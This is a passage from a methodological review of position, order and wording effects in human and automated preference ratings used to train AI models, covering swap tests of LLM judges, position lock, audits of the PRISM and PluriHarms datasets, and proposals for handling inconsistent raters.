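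If the whole bias comes from position, choosing the order at random for each rater turns it into scatter. The variance rises to 325, but a hundred raters then have a typical error of only 1.8 points. If the bias comes from the answer's length, random ordering does nothing and the error stays at 10.1. (When the question has no known answer, "true value" can at most mean the score that the same raters would give without the bias.)

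Raters can also share errors that vary from question to question. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten automated judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, and nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.206, no number of judges would be equivalent to five independent ones. Human raters' errors may be more or less correlated than those of these models.

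Li and Ding found another error that more ratings do not remove. They simulated two groups of items with the same average quality but much more variation in one group. Comparing average acceptance rates favored the more varied group 83% of the time after 30 rounds of judging and 98% after 150. When judges reject most items, a terrible item's acceptance rate can be only slightly below a typical item's, but an excellent item's can be far above it, which raises the more varied group's average. This is an error only if quality means the average on the log-odds scale, as Li and Ding define it. The plain average is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how many answers a judge accepts.

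### What an average over wordings measures

In the first disaster problem, 79% of the philosophers supported the risky program when the description counted deaths, and 32% did when it counted people saved. Averaging the two gives 55.5%, which may not describe anyone's view.

If nobody reacted to the wording in the unusual direction, 32% would choose the risky program under either wording, 21% would choose the safe one under either, and the other 47% would follow the wording. The average counts each person in that 47% as half a supporter of the risky program, which gives 32 + 23.5 = 55.5%. Among people with a stable choice, support for the risky program would be about 60%. If some people did react in the unusual direction, the stable groups would be smaller, and in the extreme case only 11% would have a stable choice. We can't tell from the experiment which of these is true, because each philosopher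 saw the first problem in only one wording. Asking the same people again would introduce carry-over, which pulled answers to the second problem towards an even split.

A neutral wording would not necessarily produce 55.5% either. Two answers can be shown in only two orders, so an average can cover both, but no list can cover every way to word a question. If a developer used two descriptions that count deaths and one that counts people saved, and the two death descriptions produced the same result, the average would be 63%, so the result depends partly on who wrote the list. One alternative is a single description that gives both numbers, 200 saved and 600 dead, though this third wording may have its own effects.

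An average makes even less sense when the wordings differ in meaning. If 65% of raters say that creating the extra happy person would be better, and 35% say that failing to create them would be bad, the average of 50% suggests that opinion is evenly divided. Most raters may instead think that creating the person is good but optional. The developer should report the two results separately.

### What to do with a judgment that flips

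Suppose a rater chooses Answer A in one order and Answer B in the other. The developer can average the two judgments, record a tie or discard the pair.

If a rater only picks a winner and the pick changes with the order, averaging and recording a tie both give each answer half a win. The two methods can differ when the rater also records the strength of the preference. On a scale from −2 to +2, a +2 for Answer A in one order and a −1 in the other average to +0.5, a narrow win for A, but a strict tie rule would still record a tie. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) treats a half-point average as a win when counting changes of winner, but as a tie when calculating agreement. The cut-off between a win and a tie is a matter of judgment, so the developer should set it in advance.

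Averaging does not reliably make judgments more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 18 automated judges on questions with known answers. Using both orders significantly improved only one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 6.1 points on one test set.

A tie is a fair record of many flips, because flips often occur when two answers are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated among close pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one model's separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, yet its forced choices between them were often unstable. A tie can be wrong, however, when the rater simply picked the same position both times. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) points out that counterbalancing gives that rater the same 50% as someone who weighed the answers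 and found them equal.

Discarding flipped pairs leaves only judgments that stayed the same in both orders, but it changes the set of questions. Suppose raters compare two AI models on 100 questions. The first model wins 40 in both orders, the second wins 20 in both orders, and 40 judgments flip. If flips count as ties, worth half a win each, the first model's win rate is 60%. If the developer discards them, it is 67%, and the result excludes the questions on which the models were hardest to separate. For philosophical answers, those could include many of the questions that most need careful judgment.

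Recording a tie is usually the safest of the three for bare choices, if the developer also keeps both original judgments. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports the pairs whose judgments changed with the order alongside its ranking, because an average would erase that information. It also counts each pair once, however many orders the judge saw. Treating the two orders as independent judgments would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

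## Swap tests of people and automated judges

In a swap test, a rater judges the same two answers in both orders, and researchers count how often the winner changes. Averaging the choices over both orders can hide these changes, even when they happen with every swap. Researchers have run many swap tests on automated judges but very few on people.

### Human raters

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts. About half read the answers, and the rest heard them in a synthetic voice. Everyone received the two answers one after the other and rated each from 1 to 100. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), with no detectable difference between text and audio. Psychologists call this a recency effect. An advantage for the first answer would be a primacy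 effect.

The effect is small compared with the score gaps that decided most comparisons. When raters chose a winner, their scores for the two answers typically differed by 34 points if they read the answers and 20 if they listened to them. A shift of 2.6 points would rarely change such a choice, but it could when the scores were close.

Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order across trials, but nobody rated the same pair again in reverse order. The result is therefore an average shift, which could come from small shifts in everyone or large shifts in a few people, so we can't tell from it how many people would have picked a different winner.

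Other studies of human raters reveal even less about order effects. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 students compare AI answers with real posts from discussion platforms, side by side and in random order. Randomizing the order keeps a position effect from biasing the totals but doesn't measure it. *PerSo* (2026) recorded how often people chose the first of two options, but the correct option came second in most of the items they saw, so people who often chose the second option may have been right rather than biased by its position.

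None of these is a direct swap test, in which the same people compare the same two AI texts in both orders. The philosophers in the trolley experiments judged imaginary actions, and the raters in the text and audio experiment judged innocuous chatbot replies. Neither experiment measures how often an expert comparing two philosophical essays would pick a different winner if the order were swapped.

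Whether people favor the first or the last answer may also depend on when they form their opinion. Psychologists have found both primacy and recency effects when people weigh a series of pieces of evidence, and recent work suggests that the effect depends on whether people update their opinion after each piece or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested language models for the same pattern in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* and found that many of them diverged from people. Position effects were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. Weighing a series of evidence differs from comparing two rival answers, but the work gives a reason to expect that raters who score each answer after reading it will show different order effects from raters who make a single choice at the end.

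### Measuring flips in automated judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early swap test of automated judges, defined consistency as the percentage of cases in which a judge gives the same result after the answers are swapped. Most of the judges favored the first position. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations, and calculated three measures. The answers came from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark.

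*Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt several times. If it is low, a change of winner after a swap may be random variation.

*Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

*Preference fairness* measures which position a judge favors when its choice flips. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the answer shown first, to 1, for a judge that always picks the answer shown second. With two answers and no ties, it equals the share of pairs in which the judge picked the second position in both orders, minus the share in which it picked the first position in both. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, keeps the same winner in 80, picks the first position twice in 15 and picks the second twice in 5. Its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is −0.10.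 A fairness of 0 can mean that a judge never flips, or that it flips equally often in each direction.

Here are the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
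| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

All four judges had a repetition stability of at least 0.89, so random variation does not explain most of the verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places. GPT-4 repeated its verdict 97% of the time on identical MT-Bench prompts but changed the winner in 18% of pairs after a swap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, so a developer needs to test a judge on the kind of material it will rate. Some judges were much less consistent when choosing the best of three answers instead of two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.70 to 0.34, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.76 to 0.68.

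A judge can give consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated and still be biased by the order of the answers, because it can repeat the same bias each time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges and was also among the most position-biased.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better. This is partly because of how they measured the gap in quality. They used the judges' own win rates and counted each flip as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge flipped on every pair, the measured gap would be zero however unequal the answers were. Still, other tests have also found that flips are concentrated among close pairs. Answer length was barely related to consistency.

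Flips remain common in more recent work. On *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges kept their verdict when the answers were swapped in 64.8% of comparisons on average. In 15.0% they chose whichever answer came first, and in 4.2% whichever came second. The remaining 16% presumably include a tie in one of the orders. The lean towards the first answer was about three times as strong for judgments of relevance as for judgments of naturalness.

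Aggregate scores can hide order effects, because opposite effects on different items can cancel. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order of two coding agents in side-by-side reviews and concluded from aggregate scores that order effects were secondary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall bias, but 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect when tested individually.

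### When quality changes the direction

An automated judge can lean towards the second answer rather than the first. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), one agreed with people 63.0% of the time when their chosen answer came first and 69.3% when it came second.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that whether a model favors the first or second option can depend on how good the options are. They had three models choose between job applicants' resumes and between wall colors for a child's room. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and had the models compare options within each tier in every order. The models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the preference switched at different tiers for different models. With resumes, Llama 3 8B favored the first option in the top two tiers, while GPT-4o-mini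 did so only in the top tier.

If the pattern also holds for essays, that is another reason to judge every pair in both orders instead of correcting all pairs with the same estimate of the position effect.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether position only breaks ties or overrides a real preference. They first set the models' temperature, which controls how much their output varies, to zero. The models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier of colors, as they might if they had no preference. But when the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the comparisons in both orders, one color won significantly more often in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and tier.

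Yin and colleagues illustrate this with two options worth 5.0 and 5.1 to a model that adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so each option wins half the time across the two orders. With some noise, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. They call a preference *fragile* if position can override it and *robust* if it survives the swap.

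If a rater's choice changes when the answers are swapped, recording a tie would hide any weak preference between them. People don't have a sampling temperature that can be adjusted, as automated judges do, but graded ratings, or choices from many people whose opinions vary, could reveal such a preference.

### A test that always showed the preferred reply first

A badly designed test can hide an order effect, as Kirin found when re-examining a network that predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Kirin had trained the network on replies in random order, but the original test always put the preferred reply first. The network picked the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs, so it got most of the test right without judging the replies. When Kirin split the scores into a part due to order and a part due to content, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as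 the content part.

The first version of the paper checked for order effects with a correlation, which can't detect a constant that a network adds to every score. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, so the network appeared to respond correctly to the swap. Suppose a positive score means that the first reply wins, and an unbiased network gives one pair +0.5 and −0.5 in the two orders and another pair +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 1.26, the network's average order effect, changes the scores to 1.76 and 0.76 for one pair and 1.46 and 1.06 for the other. The correlation stays the same, but all four scores are now positive, so the first reply wins in both orders.

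The original test also misrepresented how accuracy changed during training. Accuracy appeared to reach 95% after the second of five rounds and then fall to 62%. Kirin first attributed the peak to a well-timed learning schedule. When Kirin scored both orders, accuracy rose slightly over the five rounds, from 63.7% to 65.3%. Only the order effect had risen and fallen, and the version that scored best on the original test was the most biased of the five.

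The same thing could happen in a test of human raters. If the better answer in each test pair is always on the left, the developer may reward people for clicking on the left.

### Position lock

A judge with a position lock chooses the same position or answer letter regardless of the content. Won and colleagues tested nine models for this using 18 value dilemmas that no rule settled, such as whether to put loyalty or fairness first in a workplace decision. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, A or B, and the researchers swapped which option each letter stood for in half of the trials.

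An index of commitment summarizes the choices. If P is the share of choices for one side of a dilemma, the index is the average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over all 18 dilemmas. A model that always takes the same side of each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits its choices evenly scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed. Its votes therefore split 20 to 20 between the two sides, and counterbalancing gave it a P of exactly 0.5, the same as for a model that judged the sides evenly balanced. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and chose one side 93% of the time.

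To tell the two cases apart, Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas on which a model gave mostly the same letter both ways round. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on all 18, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These were also the three models with the lowest commitment scores. The researchers then questioned them again under other conditions:

| Share of dilemmas locked | Original client | Direct connection, no reasoning | Reasoning allowed |
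|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.00 | not available | 0.22 |

Opus's commitment score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 and then stayed about the same, at 0.64. DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.63. The original low scores were weak evidence of either model's values.

Reasoning explains at most part of Opus's fall from 0.61 to 0.22 in the table. The figure first fell to 0.39 when the software used to reach the model changed, with reasoning off both times. It fell to 0.22, a difference of three dilemmas, after the researchers allowed reasoning, but Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers.

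Other evidence on asking models to reason is mixed. Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* and found that asking for reasoning changed their response biases without removing them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that compared two answers without writing out their reasoning had fewer extreme position effects than judges that wrote it out.

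Some apparent locks are also due to chance. With 20 draws in each order, a model that picks letters at random has a 41% chance of a majority for A, the same chance of a majority for B, and an 18% chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.41², or about 34%, so such a model would appear locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's original 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 9 could be chance.

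An average of 50% is ambiguous, so a developer should report a measure of lock beside every averaged score. Won and colleagues recommend comparing the lock rate with the rate expected by chance, then analyzing the unlocked items separately. Opus's commitment score was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it was not locked and 0.17 on the other eleven.

When order decides some of a judge's verdicts, it can also make a preference look weaker without hiding it completely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analyzed choices between product descriptions written by models and by people. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own descriptions 83% of the time when swapping the order didn't change its verdict, but only 63% of the time overall, because order decided its verdict on 72% of the items.

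When a rater judges each pair once in each order, someone who picks at random will choose the same position twice in half of the pairs, but will repeat the first position about as often as the second. A rater locked onto one position will always repeat that position. The developer should therefore count the two kinds of repeat separately for each rater, since one person who always picks the first position and another who always picks the second would cancel out in the combined counts.

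Forced choices can also create false locks. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 replies to one dilemma, but the researchers' software initially extracted a letter from the refusals, which made the model look locked. With an option to decline, those replies would have been recorded as refusals.

A low lock rate does not rule out other biases from the answer format. Huang separately varied the wording of yes-or-no questions, the order of the options and their labels. Several of the newest models looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but they favored one verdict in a way that swapping words and positions could not expose. Huang instead lets the model answer in free text and has a second model record the decision. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored.

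### The QQ equality

Order can also affect answers to a series of questions. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half of the people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. The other half heard the questions in the reverse order. The share who said yes about Clinton was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, it was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share who said yes to one politician and no to the other was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

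The QQ (quantum question) equality is the prediction that the share of people who give different answers to two questions does not depend on the order of the questions. Kang (2026) recounts in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that earlier researchers found it held approximately in 72 sets of human data. The prediction comes from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, but a simpler process can also produce it. Some people may repeat their first answer when asked the second question, while the rest consider each question separately. The repeaters never give two different answers, and the others do so equally often in either order. The equality then holds as long as repeating is equally common in both orders.

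The equality therefore tests what form an order effect takes, not whether there is one. A developer could apply it by asking half the raters whether Answer A is well argued and then whether Answer B is, and asking the other half in the reverse order. If the equality failed, judgments of one answer might carry over more than judgments of the other, or raters might repeat a "yes" more readily than a "no". Passing the test would not make an average over both orders accurate. In the Gallup poll, Gore led Clinton by 18 points when only the ratings of whoever was asked about first were compared, but by only 10.5 points when the ratings from both positions were averaged.

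Kang tested the equality on one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which violated it on 13 of 18 question pairs. But on 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer in most of the measurements. A group of people rarely agrees so completely, so these probabilities are a poor substitute for the spread of answers in a poll. Swapping the answer letters also changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered answers. One pair satisfied the equality even though question order moved the answers to both questions by 39 points. Kang concludes that we cannot tell from the results how the model produced its answers.

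### What may apply to people

The arithmetic of swap tests applies to any rater, and people can also have a position lock, which ordinary attention checks can miss. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 12 of 106 participants for preferring a nonsensical answer to a coherent one. Someone who always picks the same position would pass that check whenever the coherent answer was in that position.

The size and direction of the effects probably do not carry over from automated judges to people. Automated judges differ widely from one another. The first position helped an answer on *PRIMEAPE* but hurt it slightly with human raters. Yin and colleagues know of no human study in which the direction changed with the quality of the options. A developer can't use an automated judge to estimate the order effect in people and then correct for it.

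The remedy for always choosing the same side also differs between models and people. Changing the software or allowing reasoning may help a model, but a person who always clicks on the left may be tired, bored or in a hurry. People also remember their answers, so one rater can't give 40 independent answers to the same dilemma. A more practical check is to show each rater many different pairs, randomize which answer appears on the left, and count the left clicks. An unbiased rater would choose the left-hand answer in 30 or more of 40 pairs only about once in 900 tries. This check detects a strong preference for one side but not a slight one.

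Flips plausibly concentrate among close pairs here too. Many raters may find the two answers about the extra happy person close in quality, and an advantage of two or three points out of 100 could then decide the winner.

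## Audits of rating data: the same content rated twice or in different words

A swap test needs a new experiment, but developers already hold large collections of ratings. If the same person rated the same content twice, a researcher can compare the two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for such cases.

### How the audit found its pairs

The first dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), comes from 1,500 people who talked to chatbots, often about values and controversies. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each person wrote an opening question and scored answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that recorded a hidden number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, and the person scored two of its replies at each later turn.

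In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to read the same 150 requests to an AI assistant and rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a helpful answer to each would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find similar prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of such differences in either dataset. 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

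### What the percentages count

Both figures include differences that a careful rater should produce. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained the same answer twice. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, close to the 55% they found in a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. That pool may consist largely of different models' answers to the same question, since pairing up four opening answers in each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would produce about 48,000 pairs.

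The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven had equivalent wordings and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful request higher, as the researchers thought a rater should. Differences in harm are unsurprising because Li, Mire and colleagues had an AI write 11 versions of each original request on the same topic, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Embeddings can detect that two versions share a topic but miss that one is more harmful.

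The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across all three, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other.

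The averages show whether raters' scores shifted in the same direction, which the 16.7% does not. For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the average hardly moved. Using more raters would correct for these changes. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, which suggests that many raters reacted to the wording in the same way. Using more raters would not correct for that.

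A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. One Goldman Sachs request asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold, while the other asks where the chief executive went to college. One reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output, which may sound less like sabotage. The audit also lacks a baseline. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how many people's ratings would have moved by 30 points with no change in wording.

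### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues sort changed scores into four classes, each with its own remedy. They applied the classes to 44 PRISM cases in which the question, the answer and the model were all identical, but the same person's scores differed by 15 to 90 points:

| Class | Explanation | Proposed treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | Exclude the rating or give it less weight | 25 |
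| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled yet | Train on it and represent disagreement between raters | 1 |

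One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers call a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced one time and evasive the next. One person gave a reply that merely repeated the user's question a 47 on one occasion and a 1 on another, so the 47 counts as a measurement artifact.

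The researchers could not observe why anyone's score changed. They inferred the cause mainly from the content, asking, for example, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges in the non-attitude class, but this result follows partly from the method. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political questions, which are the closest to philosophy, and of those, three were constructed preferences and one was genuine. The sample contains only changed scores, so it can't be used to estimate how common each class is among ratings in general.

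Some of the changes may have been reasonable. A reply that suits the start of a conversation can be irritating later on, and a greeting may look worse next to a friendlier one. PRISM raters also scored two replies from the same model at each later turn. If the model produced the same text twice, the rater saw two identical replies and may have moved one slider just to pick a winner. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as separate occasions but do not report how much time passed between them.

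### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This filter did not use repeated or reworded requests. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

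inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. But requests within a theme differ in harm, so a rater who separates the harmless privacy requests from the dangerous ones gets a higher ratio, and counts as less consistent, than a rater who gives them all 90.

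Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. Keeping only the low-ratio raters therefore makes the pool stricter. It may also make the pool more reliable, but the audit has no independent measure of harm to confirm this.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding the two numbers, which gives 18.7%, or from a calculation that left out some prompts. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

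### Repeats planned in advance

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and by design, six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left.

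On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They departed from it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. An expert choosing between two good philosophical essays faces a similar trade-off, so the upper end of that range seems the better guess for such raters, though nobody has measured their rate.

People who considered more facts were less consistent, as were those who took longer to choose. For example, a rater who always chose the patient with more children would be perfectly consistent. A developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may therefore end up with those who ignore most of the facts.

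Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. The four-way classification has the same problem, because ratings that are supposed to be treated differently can look exactly alike.

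### Two proposals for biased ratings

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that scores might also change because of rater state, meaning a person's mood, attention and emotional control while rating. They suspect that people who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, but they collected no ratings to test this hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain that they cite comes from content moderators, who do a different job.

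Their arithmetic shows why a small effect could matter. Suppose strained raters produce 20% of the ratings and choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. That answer's overall share then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, however many raters there are. A rise from 50% to 53% gives it a lead of about 0.12 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Training can enlarge the lead. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the AI close to its starting point. In theory, fully optimizing the AI multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12 / λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

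The proposed audit looks for preferences that drift during a session, track how much distressing material a rater has recently seen, or shift for many raters at once. The hypothesis loses support if ratings stay stable after researchers account for changes in topic, model and instructions. Repeating items on different days might reveal this bias, but swapping the two answers within a session would not, since the rater may be equally strained both times.

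Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose keeping suspect ratings but learning less from them. They add a number β to the usual formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R₂ − R₁))).

When β is near 0, the formula predicts roughly an even split whatever the two scores are, so the rating has almost no influence on training. An automated judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

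β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which the discount takes hold and k sets how abruptly it does so. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.8 gives a β of 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters. For each question, designed to provoke a known error, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and by default labeled the biased answer the winner three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the correct answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

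For one of the two datasets, the researchers also needed 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the automated judge where its judgments went in the wrong direction. Nobody can supply such labels for the question about the extra happy person. If the judge classified Answer B as a typical mistake, it would discount everyone who chose Answer B, including those with good reasons.

### How to collect ratings under several framings

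A developer can avoid most of the audit's weaknesses by planning the wordings in advance. The first step is to write the variants, which Ghafouri and colleagues say should differ only in surface features, such as word choice and sentence structure, without adding or removing information. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because the second question adds a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, although a false rumor can harm someone without being dangerous in the usual sense.

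Other people should then check the variants, ideally without knowing which result the developer expects. They should ask whether a consistent person could answer yes to one wording and no to the other. If a checker can describe such a person, the developer should treat the wordings as separate questions. Checkers may disagree even about numbers, as in the dispute over whether "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200".

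Automated checks are a weak substitute. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to reword decision problems without changing the facts, and another model to filter the results. That model's quality scores correlated with human scores at 0.62 to 0.81. But the paper's own example of a rewording that preserves the facts changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many readers would say describes a different post.

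The same study shows why plain paraphrases are a useful baseline. Making one option more vivid changed 9% to 17% of three small language models' decisions, on average. But plain paraphrases changed 11% to 19%, so vividness itself had little visible effect on how often the models switched. Rewordings that emphasized different values had a clear effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases.

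The next step is to assign the variants to different raters or different sessions. Giving each rater one wording at random is cheap and keeps one wording from influencing ratings of the other. To find out which raters change their answers with the wording, the developer has to show the same people both versions, preferably days apart. PluriHarms raters typically finished the task in about an hour, so they may have seen both versions of a request within minutes.

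Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with identical repeats of 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only very inconsistent raters. If a rater changes 2 answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for how often they change their answers runs from about 1% to 32%.

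AI stand-ins can't replace these repeat ratings. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each of 530 returning PRISM participants. GPT-4o recovered the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted people's individual judgments far less well than their own earlier judgments did. It also exaggerated position effects.

When *reporting the results*, the developer should give the figure for each wording and the spread between them as well as the mean, which may describe nobody's view. Suppose 100 people judge a pair of answers twice, two weeks apart. Half see the same wording both times, and 8 of those 50 change their choice. The other half see two different wordings, and 17 of those 50 change. The baseline is 16%, so the new wording accounts for about 18 of the 34 percentage points. (These figures are invented, and with groups this small the margin of error on the difference would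 be about 17 points.)

The developer also has to decide in advance what to do with unstable items. If raters often change their answers even when the wording stays the same, the developer can offer a "cannot judge" option or split the question into more specific ones. If only the new wording changes their answers, someone should check again whether the variants mean the same thing. If they do mean the same thing, the developer can keep the item but record the result as sensitive to wording, to avoid training the reward model on a 60% majority under one wording as if it were a settled preference. After giving both ratings, raters can also explain why they changed their minds.

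### The extra happy person in several wordings

Suppose a rater prefers Answer A when asked whether it is *better* to create the extra happy person, and Answer B when asked whether it is *bad to fail* to create them. All four of Ghafouri and colleagues' explanations could explain this. The rater may have no opinion and be clicking at random. The word "fail" may have made the rater think of a childless couple and changed the judgment. The rater may have misread the double negative and picked the wrong answer. Or the rater may hold that creating the person is good but optional, in which case both choices correctly reflect one stable view.

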